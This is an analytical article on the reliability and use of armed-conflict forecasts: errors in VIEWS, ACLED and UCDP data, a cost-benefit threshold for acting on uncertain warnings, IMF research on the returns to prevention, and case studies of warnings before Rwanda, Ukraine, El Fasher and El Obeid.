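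A forecast can be reasonable and still miss by a lot. VIEWS forecast about 7,700 deaths in the war in Israel and Palestine in 2026. At the 2025 pace, the war would have killed about 16,800 people that year. A 46 per cent chance of that toll and a 54 per cent chance of no deaths would average about 7,700, though neither outcome is close to that number. PRIO says the model allowed for the possibility that the war would end, but a single mean does not show how much probability the model gave to that.

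The forecast of 28,300 deaths in Ukraine implied a 60 per cent fall from the 2025 pace of about 71,500 a year. ACLED's clash counts show no sign of such a fall. According to the Kyiv Independent, ACLED recorded 26,500 clashes in the first 11 months of 2025, or about 555 a week. ACLED's *Ukraine war situation update* (2026) lists 578 armed clashes for 11–17 July 2026. One summer week may be busier than average, and clash counts do not measure deaths, but the forecast was probably much too low.

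VIEWS's forecast of 4,300 deaths for Sudan may have implied an even steeper fall, of almost two-thirds. When PRIO published the forecast, the known 2025 toll of the war between the army and the Rapid Support Forces was roughly 7,200, but an unsigned article on Puresource News puts the full-year toll at 12,200.

### Errors in the counts

Even a perfect model would make wrong forecasts if its data were wrong. When VIEWS made its forecast for Ukraine, its data showed 59,600 deaths there in the first ten months of 2025. The final toll of the Russia–Ukraine war for that year was at least 94,700, according to Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026). Two more months at the same pace explain about 12,000 of the difference. Some of the rest occurred on Russian soil, and VIEWS counts those deaths under Russia. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* lists about 10,200 deaths there from August 2024 to July 2025, so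 thousands of the remaining 23,000 were probably added to the count later.

The deaths are hard to count because neither Russia nor Ukraine regularly publishes its losses. According to OPB's *Conflicts are on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII* (2026), the Uppsala researchers compile the toll from open sources, including social media. They attributed 77,700 of the deaths to the Russian side and 14,000 to the Ukrainian side.

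UCDP publishes low, best and high estimates of deaths. It requires some verification of every death and describes its general rule as "moderation". The estimates can differ widely. For Mali in the first half of 2026, the low estimate was 559 state-based deaths, the best 568 and the high 1,083, so a forecast of 1,000 would be close to the high estimate but far from the best one. For Lebanon, the high estimate of 4,065 was 300 below the best estimate, which must be a mistake in the data.

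Our World in Data warns that the preliminary figures are often too low, but revisions can also lower them. The data for the first quarter of 2026 included one death from one-sided violence in Bangladesh, which the next release removed. If a model defines onset as a single death, such a correction can turn a correct warning into a false alarm. UCDP also notes that an event lasting from January into February can appear in both monthly releases, so adding them up may count it twice.

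ACLED and UCDP can measure the same war very differently. ACLED recorded at least 136 civilians killed by targeted violence in Ukraine in that July week. UCDP's preliminary count for January to June was 1,280 civilians, or about 49 a week. The periods and definitions differ, so both counts could be correct, but a forecast calibrated to one source could look badly wrong when checked against the other. Ukraine had the world's deadliest war between states in 2025 by UCDP's count, yet it ranked 11th in ACLED's Conflict Index, which also considers how widely violence spreads and how many armed groups take part.

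Small probabilities are the hardest to check because new wars are rare. If a model gives each of 100 long-peaceful countries a 0.2 per cent risk of an outbreak each month, about the rate that Mueller and Rauh found, the expected total is 2.4 outbreaks a year. Even if five occurred in one year, an evaluator could not conclude that the model understated the risk, because five or more would occur in about one year in ten if the 0.2 per cent figure were correct.

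Seeing 48 outbreaks over ten years when the forecasts implied 24 would be strong evidence that the probabilities were too low, if outbreaks were independent. But outbreaks can come in waves, as the Arab uprisings did, and a wave gives less evidence than the same number of separate outbreaks. Forecasters also replace their models long before ten years are up, as VIEWS has done twice since 2022.

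## When is an uncertain warning worth acting on?

An official who receives a warning of a 5 per cent risk of war cannot wait ten years to find out whether the figure was well calibrated. The probability is also only one of four quantities that matter for the decision. Acting is worthwhile when

p × e × L > C

where p is the probability of conflict if nobody acts, e is the share of the harm that action prevents, L is the harm a conflict would cause and C is the cost of acting. The left side is the harm that action prevents on average.

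Suppose a war would cause losses of 100 units, acting costs 1 unit, and action prevents a fifth of the losses. If p is the probability of war, acting is worthwhile when p × 0.2 × 100 is more than 1, which means when p is above 5 per cent. In general, the threshold is C ÷ (e × L), where C is the cost of acting, e is the share of losses that action prevents, and L is the total loss from war.

A warning can therefore justify action even if it is much more likely to be wrong than right. The model whose warnings came true 7.5 per cent of the time is above this threshold. Acting on all 107 of its warnings would cost 107 units and prevent 8 × 0.2 × 100 = 160 units of harm, even though 99 of the warnings were false alarms.

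### Why the threshold depends on whether prevention works

The table keeps L at 100 and C at 1 and changes only the share of harm that action prevents.

| Share of harm prevented (e) | Acting pays if the risk is above |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2% |
| 25% | 4% |
| 20% | 5% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 5% | 20% |
| 2% | 50% |
| 1% | Never |

If action prevents 10 per cent of the harm instead of 20, warnings with 7.5 per cent precision are no longer worth acting on, even though the forecasts are the same. Halving the share of harm that action prevents (e) reduces the expected benefit of acting as much as halving the probability of war (p), so learning which interventions work can be as useful as building a better forecasting model. With these costs, an official who waits until war is more likely than not is behaving as if action prevented only 2 per cent of the harm.

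Mueller and Rauh applied this reasoning to their own forecasts for 2005–2020. They assumed that each outbreak costs $100 billion and each month of prevention in one country costs $1 billion, then looked for the risk level at which intervening would have kept total costs lowest. If prevention works one time in four, the best threshold is 4.7 per cent, and if it works one time in twenty, it is about 20 per cent. The formula gives 4 and 20 per cent. The two methods would agree exactly if the model's stated risks matched the real ones. If the model is overconfident, and a stated risk of 20 per cent is really 10 per cent, an official who acts on it when prevention works one time in twenty spends twice what the action is worth.

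Conflict breaks out after only about 3 per cent of peaceful months, so an official who intervened everywhere, without a forecast, would act on about 33 quiet cases for every real outbreak. At a one-in-four success rate, each dollar would prevent about 75 cents of harm. If the official acted only on forecasts above the 4.7 per cent threshold, 16 per cent of interventions would come before an outbreak, and each dollar would prevent about $4 of harm.

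These calculations assume that each outbreak costs $100 billion, which is very high. At that rate, the 2,112 outbreaks in the data, many of them single attacks, would have cost $211 trillion, about twice the world's annual output. Mueller and Rauh compare their figure with Syria, where the World Bank put the loss of GDP from 2011 to 2016 at $226 billion, but few outbreaks turn into wars like Syria's. If the average outbreak cost $10 billion and action succeeded one time in four, the threshold for acting would be a 40 per cent risk instead of 4 per cent.

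The assumed cost of acting may also be too high. Mueller and Rauh expect prevention to be much cheaper in countries without recent conflict, where it need not involve soldiers. If a month of mediation cost $100 million, the threshold for acting would fall to 0.4 per cent. The lower cost matters most in countries that have long been at peace, where fewer than one warning in 100 may come true. At $1 billion a month, acting on those warnings would cost more than it saved, even if prevention always worked.

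### The IMF study

The formula describes a single decision, but an official can act now, next quarter or after fighting starts. *The Urgency of Conflict Prevention* (Mueller, Rauh and colleagues, 2024), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, models this series of choices. The work grew out of an earlier project for the British Foreign Office. In *Dynamic Early Warning and Action Model*, Mueller, Rauh and Ruggieri describe that project as a benchmark for the ministry's internal debates about which countries to prioritise.

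The model uses forecasts from conflictforecast.org. A statistical method called a hidden Markov model uses them to place every country in one of 12 risk stages for each month from 2000 to April 2023. Countries in stages 1 to 4 are at very low risk. Those in stages 5 and 6 have generally been peaceful for years but are at higher risk, and almost all of those in stages 7 to 10 have had recent violence. Countries in stages 11 and 12 are in ongoing conflict, with an average of 6 and 71 deaths per million people respectively.

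The researchers then counted how often countries moved from one stage to another. A country at very low risk has a 97 per cent chance of still being at very low risk three months later. A country with high violence goes through a period of high risk before it returns to very low risk, and during that period it can easily fall back into war. Economists call this cycle the conflict trap.

The researchers assign a cost to each stage, including lost GDP, which shrinks by 2.7 per cent in a year in stage 11 and by 9.2 per cent in stage 12. They value each death at $900,000 and each refugee at $100, and add the cost of emergency aid. Acting costs $3 per person per year plus an amount that rises with the expected number of deaths. Under their most expensive assumption, acting in a country with Pakistan's population would cost $164 million a quarter in stage 4 and $9.45 billion in stage 12. Acting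 slightly raises the chance of moving to a safer stage and slightly lowers the chance of moving to a more dangerous one. An algorithm then calculates when acting is worth the cost, given that the official can also act later.

Each dollar spent on prevention saves $26 to $75 in countries without recent violence, $103 in high-risk countries with recent violence, and $27 in countries with high violence. These are averages for groups of countries, so the range from $26 to $75 is not a margin of error. An earlier World Bank estimate was $16. The new figures are higher mainly because avoiding one war also avoids the later wars that tend to follow it.

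Later publications have repeated these figures without their assumptions. The IMF's *How Sound Economic Policy Can Help Prevent Conflict* (2025) gives the public a range of $26 to $103 without mentioning how effective the researchers assumed prevention to be. Monnier and colleagues use the same numbers to make a business case for prevention.

### What the returns depend on

The most important assumption is that prevention works. Mueller and colleagues assumed that action succeeds in 2, 5 or 10 per cent of cases, rather than using the measured effect of a particular programme, and their headline returns come from the 5 per cent scenario. For comparison, they looked at countries whose government balance improved by at least 1.5 per cent of GDP more than the IMF had forecast. Conflict deaths there fell by about 9 per cent relative to similar countries, roughly the model's result at a 10 per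 cent success rate.

Including cost makes the comparison less reassuring. Paying for such an improvement with grants would cost about $10 per person in Chad and $100 in Libya, not $3, which would reduce a return of $75 to about $22 and $2 respectively. The researchers reply that grants bring other benefits, and that prevention in peaceful countries would return more than it costs even at more than $200 per person. They also acknowledge that it is hard to prove that the better budgets caused the fall in violence.

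Much of the return comes from avoiding lost economic growth. Without that benefit, acting in the most pessimistic scenario pays only in stages 6, 8, 9 and 10. The estimates of lost growth compare the same country's economy in different stages, but an economic crisis can also help to start a war, so the war may not have caused all of the loss. Other research does support a large cost of conflict. Mueller and colleagues cite an estimate that the conflict trap leaves income per person in the worst-affected countries about 50 per cent lower than it would otherwise be. The figure of $100 per refugee is probably far too low, which would make prevention look less valuable than it is.

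The model also assumes that governments can start a policy within a quarter of receiving a forecast, and that action works equally well in every stage and never makes matters worse. One study that Mueller and colleagues cite found that investment by multinational companies, particularly where it takes up land, increased the number of violent conflicts in Africa, which suggests that action can make matters worse. If it does, e is negative and no forecast can justify acting.

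The researchers say they did not set out to find the true value of specific interventions, and their dollar figures depend too heavily on assumptions to use in a budget. The finding that the benefits of acting exceed the costs in high-risk countries with recent violence is more reliable, because it mostly holds whether or not the estimates include lost economic growth. The case for acting before any violence is weaker when those losses are left out.

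*If You Only Have a Hammer* (Rauh, Seimon and colleagues, 2024), which sets out the method, finds that being able to de-escalate a conflict later reduces the incentive to prevent it. Suppose a war would cost 100 units, but a late intervention costing 20 would save 50. The war would then cost 70, including the intervention, and the threshold in the first example would rise from 5 to about 7 per cent. Prevention, however, makes de-escalation more attractive, because a country that has been calmed is more likely to stay calm. The paper also finds that the benefits of prevention depend critically on using forecasts systematically.

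### How much violence does action prevent?

The best evidence on e comes from countries that were already at war. *Building Bridges to Peace* (Mueller and Rauh, 2023) examines more than 440 power-sharing agreements signed between 1989 and 2020. Almost 90 per cent of them did not end the violence completely, but warring parties sign such agreements when violence is intense and likely to continue. Comparing these countries with peaceful ones would therefore be misleading, so the paper compares them with countries that had a similar forecast of violence but no agreement.

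For the 73 most comprehensive agreements, violence was 20 percentage points less common after 12 months and 60 per cent less intense. Another version of the study, *Building Bridges to Peace* (2024), gives much smaller effects for comprehensive agreements, with violence 10 per cent less common and 30 per cent less intense. Across all 440 agreements, violence was 8 per cent less common and 18 per cent less intense. In the first example, the threshold would be 1.7 per cent if e were 60 per cent, and 5.6 per cent if e were 18 per cent.

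Even the smaller figures may be too high. Parties that sign an agreement may already have decided to stop fighting, and a forecast based on news and past violence may not detect that. Mueller and Rauh found no clear difference in trends before the agreements, which makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

Economic measures seem to have smaller effects. In the IMF study, lending programmes reduced the likelihood of violence by 1.5 to 4 percentage points on average. An unexpectedly large fall in unemployment reduced it by 1.1 points.

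In *The Extraordinary Relationship between Peacekeeping and Peace*, Walter, Howard and Fortna (2020) reviewed the statistical research and concluded that peacekeeping works, and that the remaining questions are how, when and why. Hegre, Hultman and Mokleiv Nygård (2019) simulated different UN policies for 2001–2013 in *Evaluating the Conflict-Reducing Effect of UN Peacekeeping Operations*. They estimated that spending $200 billion on missions with strong mandates would have reduced major armed conflict by up to two-thirds and saved 150,000 lives, compared with no peacekeeping.

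That is about $1.3 million per life, more than the $900,000 value per death used in the IMF study. At that value, the missions would also have to prevent economic damage and displacement to be worth the money, and they probably would.

The simulation also assumes missions in places where they may have been impossible. According to PRIO, strong missions in most conflicts could have cut the number of major wars in 2013 from six to two or three. The six included the war in Syria, whose government was allied with Russia, which has a veto on the UN Security Council.

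Success rates for peacekeeping vary with the definition of success. Dorn and Collins (2020), in *Peacekeeping Works*, cite one study in which missions kept a new peace in 85 per cent of cases but did not significantly shorten ongoing wars. In another, 75 per cent of missions in Africa were classed as failures because war returned within ten years.

Neither percentage is a value for e, because e also depends on how often peace would have held without peacekeepers. If it would have held in 60 per cent of cases, a success rate of 85 per cent means that missions prevented 25 of every 40 relapses, or 62 per cent. If it would have held in 80 per cent, they prevented 5 of every 20, or 25 per cent.

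Researchers know far less about prevention in countries that have been at peace for years. Mueller and Rauh wrote in 2021 that nobody had quantified prevention efforts outside countries with a history of conflict. Forecasts are also weakest for long-peaceful countries, so an official deciding whether to act in one has poor estimates of both p and e.

### What false alarms cost

The formula includes the direct cost of false alarms, because the official pays C whether or not a war was coming. At the 4.7 per cent threshold, five of every six interventions are false alarms, but the policy's benefits still exceed its costs under Mueller and Rauh's assumptions. Some actions waste less when the warning is wrong. A jobs programme helps people even if no war was coming, whereas troops sent to a quiet border achieve little. UNICEF, the UN children's agency, calls for a "no-regrets" attitude to early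 action.

An official with a limited budget has to rank cases and cannot act on every warning above a threshold, because money spent on a false alarm is not available elsewhere. The riskiest country does not always come first, since action may prevent more harm in another. Suppose war would cost 100 units in either of two countries, and acting costs the same in both. In the first, the risk is 30 per cent, but action would prevent only 5 per cent of the harm, so acting saves 1.5 units on average. In the second, the risk is 8 per cent, but action would prevent 40 per cent of the harm, so acting saves 3.2 units on average.

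A public false alarm can also hurt the country it concerns. Research cited in the IMF study finds that fear of violence lowers asset prices, and that persistent bad press after the deaths of foreigners can effectively stop travel to a country. A warning that scares off investors could even make conflict more likely. Mueller and Rauh leave this out of their model but acknowledge that published forecasts may change how local and foreign actors behave.

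They also leave out any loss of trust, so the hundredth false alarm costs the same as the first. That would be wrong if officials stopped listening. Suppose the model with 7.5 per cent precision has a more cautious version that gives only 40 warnings, 4 of them correct. If officials act on every warning, the original model is better, with a net benefit of 53 units against 40. If its false alarms lead them to ignore half of its warnings at random, its net benefit falls to about 27, and the cautious version is better. The actual loss of trust would have to be measured, and it could differ between a minister who sees one warning a year and an analyst who sees dozens a month.

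### When successful prevention makes a forecast look wrong

Suppose a well-calibrated model gives each of 100 countries a 30 per cent risk of war. Governments act in all of them and stop a third of the wars, so 20 break out instead of 30. An evaluator who looks only at the outcomes would conclude that the model exaggerated the risk.

If the evaluator wrongly lowers the model's risk estimates, people can die as a result. Suppose a war costs 12 times as much as acting and acting prevents a third of wars, so acting is worthwhile only when the risk is above 25 per cent. The next year, the corrected model gives the same countries a 20 per cent risk, so nobody acts, and 30 wars break out.

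The same thing can happen without an evaluator when a model learns from past data. If mediators often prevent wars after a certain kind of political crisis, the model will assign such crises a fairly low risk. Its forecasts then describe the risk given the usual response, but the p in the formula is the risk if nobody responds. Using the forecast as p therefore makes prevention look less necessary in the kinds of crises where it has worked well.

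Mueller and colleagues found that forecasts made in the month before a power-sharing agreement were systematically too pessimistic about the following 12 months. VIEWS's 2022 forecast was also too high because of the truce in Yemen. Both count as ordinary errors under a scoring rule.

Researchers can also use these errors to measure the effect of prevention. If 20 wars break out in 100 countries where governments acted, and 30 in 100 countries with the same forecast where they did not, action appears to have stopped a third of the wars. The comparison requires a record of who acted on which warning, and when. It also assumes that governments did not choose the most dangerous cases. Suppose they acted where they privately knew that the risk was 40 per cent, so that 40 wars would have broken out without action. Stopping a third of them would still leave about 27, and compared with the 30 elsewhere,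 action would seem to have stopped only about a tenth.

Prevention still cannot explain most false alarms. Suppose governments had acted on all 107 warnings from the model with 7.5 per cent precision and stopped a fifth of the wars that would otherwise have broken out. Without their action there would have been 10 wars instead of 8, so prevention would account for 2 of the 99 false alarms.

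## What happened to the warnings before Rwanda, Ukraine and El Fasher?

Specific warnings reached governments or the UN weeks or months before the genocide in Rwanda in 1994, Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and the massacre in the Sudanese city of El Fasher in 2025. These warnings were based on direct information, such as an informant's account, intercepted messages or satellite images, and statistical models played almost no part in them.

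### Rwanda, 1994

On 11 January 1994 Roméo Dallaire, the Canadian general who commanded the UN peacekeepers in Rwanda, sent a cable to UN headquarters in New York about an informant who trained the Interahamwe, the ruling party's militia. The informant said his superiors had ordered him to register every Tutsi in the capital, Kigali, and he suspected the list was for their extermination. He said his men could kill up to 1,000 Tutsi in 20 minutes. He also described a plan to kill some Belgian soldiers so that Belgium would pull its troops out of the UN force, and he offered to lead the peacekeepers to a hidden store of weapons.

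The cable identified the likely victims, the killers and their method, but gave no date. Dallaire wrote that he had doubts about the informant's sudden change of heart and could not rule out a trap, but he still planned to seize the weapons within 36 hours.

Bacre Waly Ndiaye, a UN human rights investigator, reported in August 1993 that the killings of Tutsi might already meet the legal definition of genocide. In late January 1994 a CIA analyst estimated that renewed fighting could kill half a million people in the worst case.

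Dallaire's cable went to the UN Secretary-General's military adviser. The peacekeeping department, which Kofi Annan then headed, refused within a day to allow the raid, which it considered beyond the force's mandate. It told Dallaire to take his information to President Juvénal Habyarimana, whose party ran the militia, and to the ambassadors of Belgium, France and the United States. The department did not pass the cable to the Security Council.

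Jacques-Roger Booh-Booh, the diplomat who headed the UN mission, gave UN headquarters in New York a more hopeful picture than Dallaire did. Headquarters largely saw Rwanda as a slow peace process between the government's army and the rebel Rwandan Patriotic Front. It also feared a repeat of Somalia, where 18 US soldiers had died in a failed raid three months earlier.

On 6 April attackers shot down Habyarimana's plane, and within hours soldiers and militiamen began killing Tutsi and opposition politicians. The next day they killed ten Belgian peacekeepers, and Belgium withdrew its contingent, as the informant had said the planners intended. On 20 April Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali gave the Security Council three options: a massive reinforcement with powers to use force, a cut to about 270 people, or complete withdrawal. The Council chose the cut. In mid-May it authorised 5,500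 troops, but most of them arrived after the genocide had ended in July.

Dallaire has long argued that about 5,000 well-equipped soldiers could have stopped most of the killing. But the political scientist Alan Kuperman calculated in 2001 that even a large US intervention, launched as soon as Washington could have recognised the genocide, would have saved about 125,000 people, or a quarter of the Tutsi he estimated were killed. His calculation starts in late April, so it is little help in judging what a raid on the weapons in January could have achieved.

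Human Rights Watch put the number of dead at 500,000 or more and the UN's 1999 inquiry put it at about 800,000. A Rwandan government census counted just over a million, but it included victims of earlier massacres, back to October 1990.

No statistical system could have warned of the Rwandan genocide in 1994, and the CIA commissioned its State Failure Task Force only that year. A modern model would probably have rated Rwanda as dangerous because of its civil war from 1990 to 1993, but its data would not have included the lists of Tutsi or the weapons caches. VIEWS now forecasts only deaths in state-based conflict, so its forecasts would not have covered most of the genocide's deaths.

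### Ukraine, 2022

In the autumn of 2021, US intelligence agencies concluded from satellite images, intercepted communications and human sources that Russia was preparing a large-scale invasion of Ukraine. In early November President Joe Biden sent William Burns, the director of the CIA, to Moscow to tell the Russian leadership that the United States knew of the plans. In early December US officials told reporters that Russia was planning an offensive with up to 175,000 troops, possibly as soon as the start of 2022. On 18 February 2022, six days before Russia attacked, Biden said he was convinced that Vladimir Putin had decided to invade and that Kyiv was a target.

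The US warnings about Ukraine were wrong on one detail, the date. US officials had told allies that Russia might attack on 16 February 2022, and Russian officials mocked the warning when that day passed quietly. Russia invaded eight days later, beginning the largest war in Europe since 1945, but anyone scoring forecasts by the day would have recorded the warning as a false alarm.

Washington gave its findings to NATO allies and Ukraine's government, and declassified much of the material for the public. The British government did the same, and said in January that Russia was looking for a pro-Russian politician to install in Kyiv. Both governments wanted to make it harder for Russia to invent a pretext.

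Several European governments accepted that Russian troops had massed near Ukraine but doubted that Putin would use them for a full invasion. Thierry Burkhard, the head of France's armed forces, later said French intelligence had expected the cost of conquering Ukraine to be monstrous and thought Russia had other options. The French were right that the cost would be high, but Russia invaded anyway. Some officials also remembered the false US claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003. Bruno Kahl, the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, was in Kyiv when the invasion began and had to leave by road.

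Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, also played down the danger in public. In late January he complained that talk of imminent war was causing panic and hurting the economy, and investors were indeed already pulling money out of the country. Ukraine's intelligence chiefs disagreed with one another. Kyrylo Budanov, who led military intelligence, had said in November that Russia was preparing to attack by early February.

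In December 2021, Biden ruled out sending US troops to fight in Ukraine. Western governments could still threaten sanctions or impose them in advance, send weapons, negotiate over NATO, or help Ukraine prepare. They threatened sanctions and kept talking. Britain flew in about 2,000 anti-tank missiles in January 2022, and the United States and the Baltic states also sent weapons. Germany offered 5,000 helmets. On 19 February, Zelensky asked Western leaders in Munich why they were waiting until after an attack to impose sanctions.

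The warnings did not deter Russia, but they helped others prepare. Western governments had sanctions ready and adopted them within days of the invasion. Ukraine dispersed aircraft and air defences shortly before the first strikes, so many Russian missiles hit empty positions. But the same intelligence agencies badly misjudged how the war would go. US officials thought Kyiv could fall within days, which made some governments reluctant to send heavy weapons that Russia might capture.

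Estimates of the war's death toll vary by source and by whether they count civilians or soldiers. The UN had verified the deaths of about 15,000 civilians by the end of 2025 and says the real number is much higher. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, estimated in mid-2025 that up to 250,000 Russian soldiers and between 60,000 and 100,000 Ukrainian soldiers had died. Ukraine's government put its own military deaths lower, at 46,000 by February 2025.

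The main public forecasting systems were not built to foresee an invasion of Ukraine. The doubters in Paris and Berlin were reasoning from something like a base rate, since Russia had massed troops near Ukraine in the spring of 2021 and then pulled some of them back.

### El Fasher, 2025

El Fasher, the capital of North Darfur, was the last large city in Darfur that Sudan's army held against the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces (RSF). The RSF besieged the city from the spring of 2024 and captured it on 26 October 2025. The RSF's record made the danger easy to see. In 2023 its fighters had massacred members of the Masalit, a non-Arab people, in the city of El Geneina, and the force grew out of the militias that carried out mass killings in Darfur twenty years earlier.

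The most detailed warnings about El Fasher came from Yale University's Humanitarian Research Lab, which uses satellite images and other open information to spot threats to civilians. In August 2025 the lab reported that the Rapid Support Forces had built more than 31 km of earth walls around the city since May, closing off most routes out. The lab's director, Nathaniel Raymond, also briefed British officials in private, as he told MPs at a hearing in June 2026 (International Development Committee, *UK response to atrocity and conflict prevention*, 2026).

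Raymond says he told the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO) on 15 May 2024 that his lab had tracked phones from RSF bases to company premises in Abu Dhabi, which pointed to support from the United Arab Emirates (UAE). By his account, he told senior staff of David Lammy, then Foreign Secretary, in January 2025 that the RSF was an urgent threat to Zamzam, a huge camp for displaced people near El Fasher. An attack burned part of the camp within about ten days, and the RSF overran it in April. On 26 September 2025, a month before El Fasher fell, he says he told a British diplomat at the UN that the RSF was trying to breach the last minefield around the city and that it was about to fall. He drafted a cable for the diplomat to send to London, but doesn't know whether it was sent.

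Britain was an obvious recipient of the warnings because it is the Security Council's "penholder" on Sudan, meaning it drafts the Council's resolutions on the country. Raymond's team had about two dozen private meetings with Lammy's office, according to *David Lammy 'Could Have Prevented Genocidal Massacre in Sudan'* (Sheera, 2026). Other recipients included the United States and the rest of the Council.

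Two days after El Fasher fell, Kate Foster, the Foreign Office's Africa director, told MPs that the risk had been "coming over an extended period of time", according to the International Development Committee's *The situation in Sudan* (2025). No official has come forward with an assessment that the city was safe. But officials disagreed with Raymond about when to warn. He says the Foreign Office told him in 2024 to warn only once that the city was falling, when he was sure. Kate Ferguson of Protection Approaches, a British charity that works to prevent atrocities, gave a similar account of this "don't cry wolf" attitude at the same hearing.

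The demand for a single, certain warning was hard to meet. El Fasher held out for about eighteen months, so anyone who said in mid-2024 that it was about to fall would have been wrong by more than a year. But a late warning left almost no time to get civilians out.

#### The four options

The clearest record of the choices in London comes from the Independent Commission for Aid Impact (ICAI), which scrutinises British aid spending. ICAI's *UK aid to Sudan* describes an internal FCDO paper of October 2024 on how to protect civilians. It listed four options:

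- an international protection mechanism
- protection work led by local people
- support for accountability and contact with armed groups
- more protection through humanitarian aid

The FCDO chose the fourth, which ICAI calls the least ambitious. It gave the International Committee of the Red Cross an extra £10 million for work that included protection, and supported two other organisations that work on protection and mediation. Officials told ICAI that they saw the value of local protection work, but that the country team was overstretched and could not take on a complex new programme. In a heading, ICAI attributes the choice to "resource constraints".

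Ferguson rejects that explanation. In evidence to the International Development Committee, she blamed a culture in which it is safe to hesitate and the lack of a strategy, and described reluctance within the Sudan team towards the idea of atrocity prevention itself. At the same hearing, Baroness Chapman, the minister responsible for Africa, disputed the finding itself. She said she did not believe ministers had ever received a set of Sudan options and failed to choose the most ambitious one, and promised to correct the record if she was wrong. She had held the Africa post only since September 2025, nearly a year after the paper.

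ICAI and Chapman could both be right. ICAI writes that the FCDO chose the option, not that ministers did, so officials may have made the choice without putting it to them. One MP suggested that the minister and ICAI might instead rank the options differently. Ferguson said somebody should find out who made the decision, because a choice of that weight should go to a minister.

The effect of the other options is also uncertain. An international protection mechanism would probably have needed Security Council approval, and in November 2024 Russia vetoed a British-drafted resolution on protecting civilians that the other 14 members supported. Foster told MPs that her team had proposed protection options at various times but could not get agreement on them. The second and third options did not need a Security Council vote, so the veto does not explain why Britain passed them over.

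In November 2025, after the Guardian reported ICAI's finding, government sources pointed to more than £120 million in aid for Sudan that was "making a difference on the ground", according to Arab News' *UK rejected plans to help stop atrocities in Sudan, says report* (2025). In December the government accepted all seven of ICAI's recommendations. By its own account in ICAI's *Initial government update on UK aid to Sudan review* (2026), the government then sent more than 15 extra staff to work on Sudan, including advisers on atrocity prevention. In February 2026 it launched a coalition of states to prevent atrocities there, which has grown to seven members. ICAI's follow-up concludes that Britain now pursues more of the 2024 options than before, though ICAI will not judge the results until April 2027.

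#### The United Arab Emirates

Raymond gives a different reason for the weak response. He says Britain put its economic and security ties with the UAE ahead of protecting El Fasher, and that officials told him of significant private pressure from the Emirates. He also says the FCDO asked him to publish evidence of the UAE's role so that the government would not have to present its own. The UAE denies arming the RSF.

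Chapman said the charge did not match her experience. She told MPs that about a dozen countries were interfering in Sudan, and that naming one in public might lose Britain its influence without stopping the weapons. She also doubted that doing so would have saved El Fasher.

Evidence from FCDO staff supports part of Raymond's account. They told ICAI that their approach to Gulf countries had to accommodate commercial relationships and regional security cooperation, and ICAI concluded that such considerations had constrained Britain's political stance. This confirms that the relationship with the UAE mattered, but only the government's internal documents could establish whether ministers weighed a specific warning about El Fasher against it and chose the UAE.

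#### What governments did

The strongest step before the city fell was Resolution 2736 of June 2024, drafted by Britain, in which the Security Council demanded that the RSF end the siege. Raymond says that his lab then saw RSF vehicles halt and that tens of thousands of civilians, perhaps more than 100,000, escaped during the pause. Citing a confidential source, he attributes the pause to an order from Abu Dhabi. He thinks the attack resumed once the RSF and its backers saw that nobody would enforce the resolution.

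If he is right, a warning led to action that saved many lives, and Britain deserves part of the credit. But the RSF may have paused without any order from abroad, because Sudan's army killed its senior commander in the area on 14 June, the day after the vote.

Britain's later measures were mostly aid and diplomacy. It pledged another £113 million for Sudan and its neighbours in November 2024, and in April 2025 it co-hosted a conference in London that ended without an agreed communiqué. In early October 2025, as conditions in North Darfur worsened, it brought forward £10 million for a humanitarian fund. After El Fasher fell, it called a Security Council session for 30 October, and on 12 December it imposed sanctions on four targets over the atrocities, according to Parallel Parliament (2025), a site that republishes parliamentary records.

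#### How many people died

Estimates of the number killed in El Fasher differ by a factor of ten. In a Commons debate four days after the city fell, an MP cited reports that 460 people might have died in a maternity hospital alone, according to Westminster Brief's *Sudan*. In February 2026 the UN human rights office said it had documented more than 6,000 killings in the first three days of the final assault and that the real toll was much higher. Sheera's article gives a toll of more than 60,000 but doesn't explain how anyone arrived at that figure.

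The low figures count deaths that investigators could document in a city outsiders could hardly reach. High figures generally start from the number of missing residents, some of whom may have fled or be in captivity. The Yale lab's report of 16 December 2025 covers the month after the city fell and describes mass killing and the disposal of bodies, which suggests that many deaths will never be counted. Global Rift's *Sudan's Army Is Winning Back Kordofan. Peace Is No Closer* (2026) cites "at least 59,000" deaths for the whole war. The high estimate for El Fasher alone exceeds that minimum for all of Sudan.

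#### What the models could show

Throughout 2025, VIEWS published forecasts for the map cells around El Fasher, and CAST published forecasts for the province of North Darfur. Neither PRIO nor ACLED appears to have published a comparison of those forecasts with what happened. Both systems rely heavily on data on recent violence, so both must have rated the area as one of the more dangerous in Africa, which everyone involved already knew.

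The PRIO forecast for 2026 gives some indication of how the fall of El Fasher affected VIEWS forecasts. It put battle deaths in Sudan at 4,300, more than double the projection of a month earlier. The earlier projection must therefore have been below about 2,150 deaths for the year, or 180 a month, compared with about 700 a month in 2025. This means the system was forecasting far fewer deaths just before the war's worst massacre. The newest data in the later forecast were for October 2025, the month El Fasher fell, and that month's fighting probably raised the forecast. A new version of the model, released in November, may explain part of the increase.

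Even a perfect forecast from VIEWS or CAST would have missed the main danger. The people who died after the RSF entered the city were mostly civilians killed in massacres, which VIEWS leaves out. CAST includes massacres but counts events, so a raid that kills one person and a massacre that kills hundreds can each count as one. Raymond's evidence was about where the RSF's vehicles were and what stood between them and the residents, which neither system measures.

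### El Obeid, 2026

Eight months after El Fasher fell, the RSF was massing around El Obeid, the capital of North Kordofan and a city of half a million people. Radio Dabanga's *Possible siege preparations around North Kordofan capital, El Obeid* reported that Yale's lab had seen the army and its allies building earthworks there in January 2026, apparently to prepare for a siege.

This time the warnings were more forceful and came from more senior officials and bodies. On 18 June Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, warned of serious international crimes if the RSF attacked, according to allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026). allAfrica also reported that two days later the Security Council warned of an imminent threat of mass atrocities and called on the RSF to halt its offensive. The UN issued a "red alert" in early July, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Sounds 'Red Alert' Over 'Catastrophe'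 in Sudan's El-Obeid* (2026). In mid-July Nazhat Khan, deputy prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, told the Council, "We cannot say we did not know", according to Arab News' *Why fears are growing that Sudan's El-Obeid could become the next El-Fasher* (2026).

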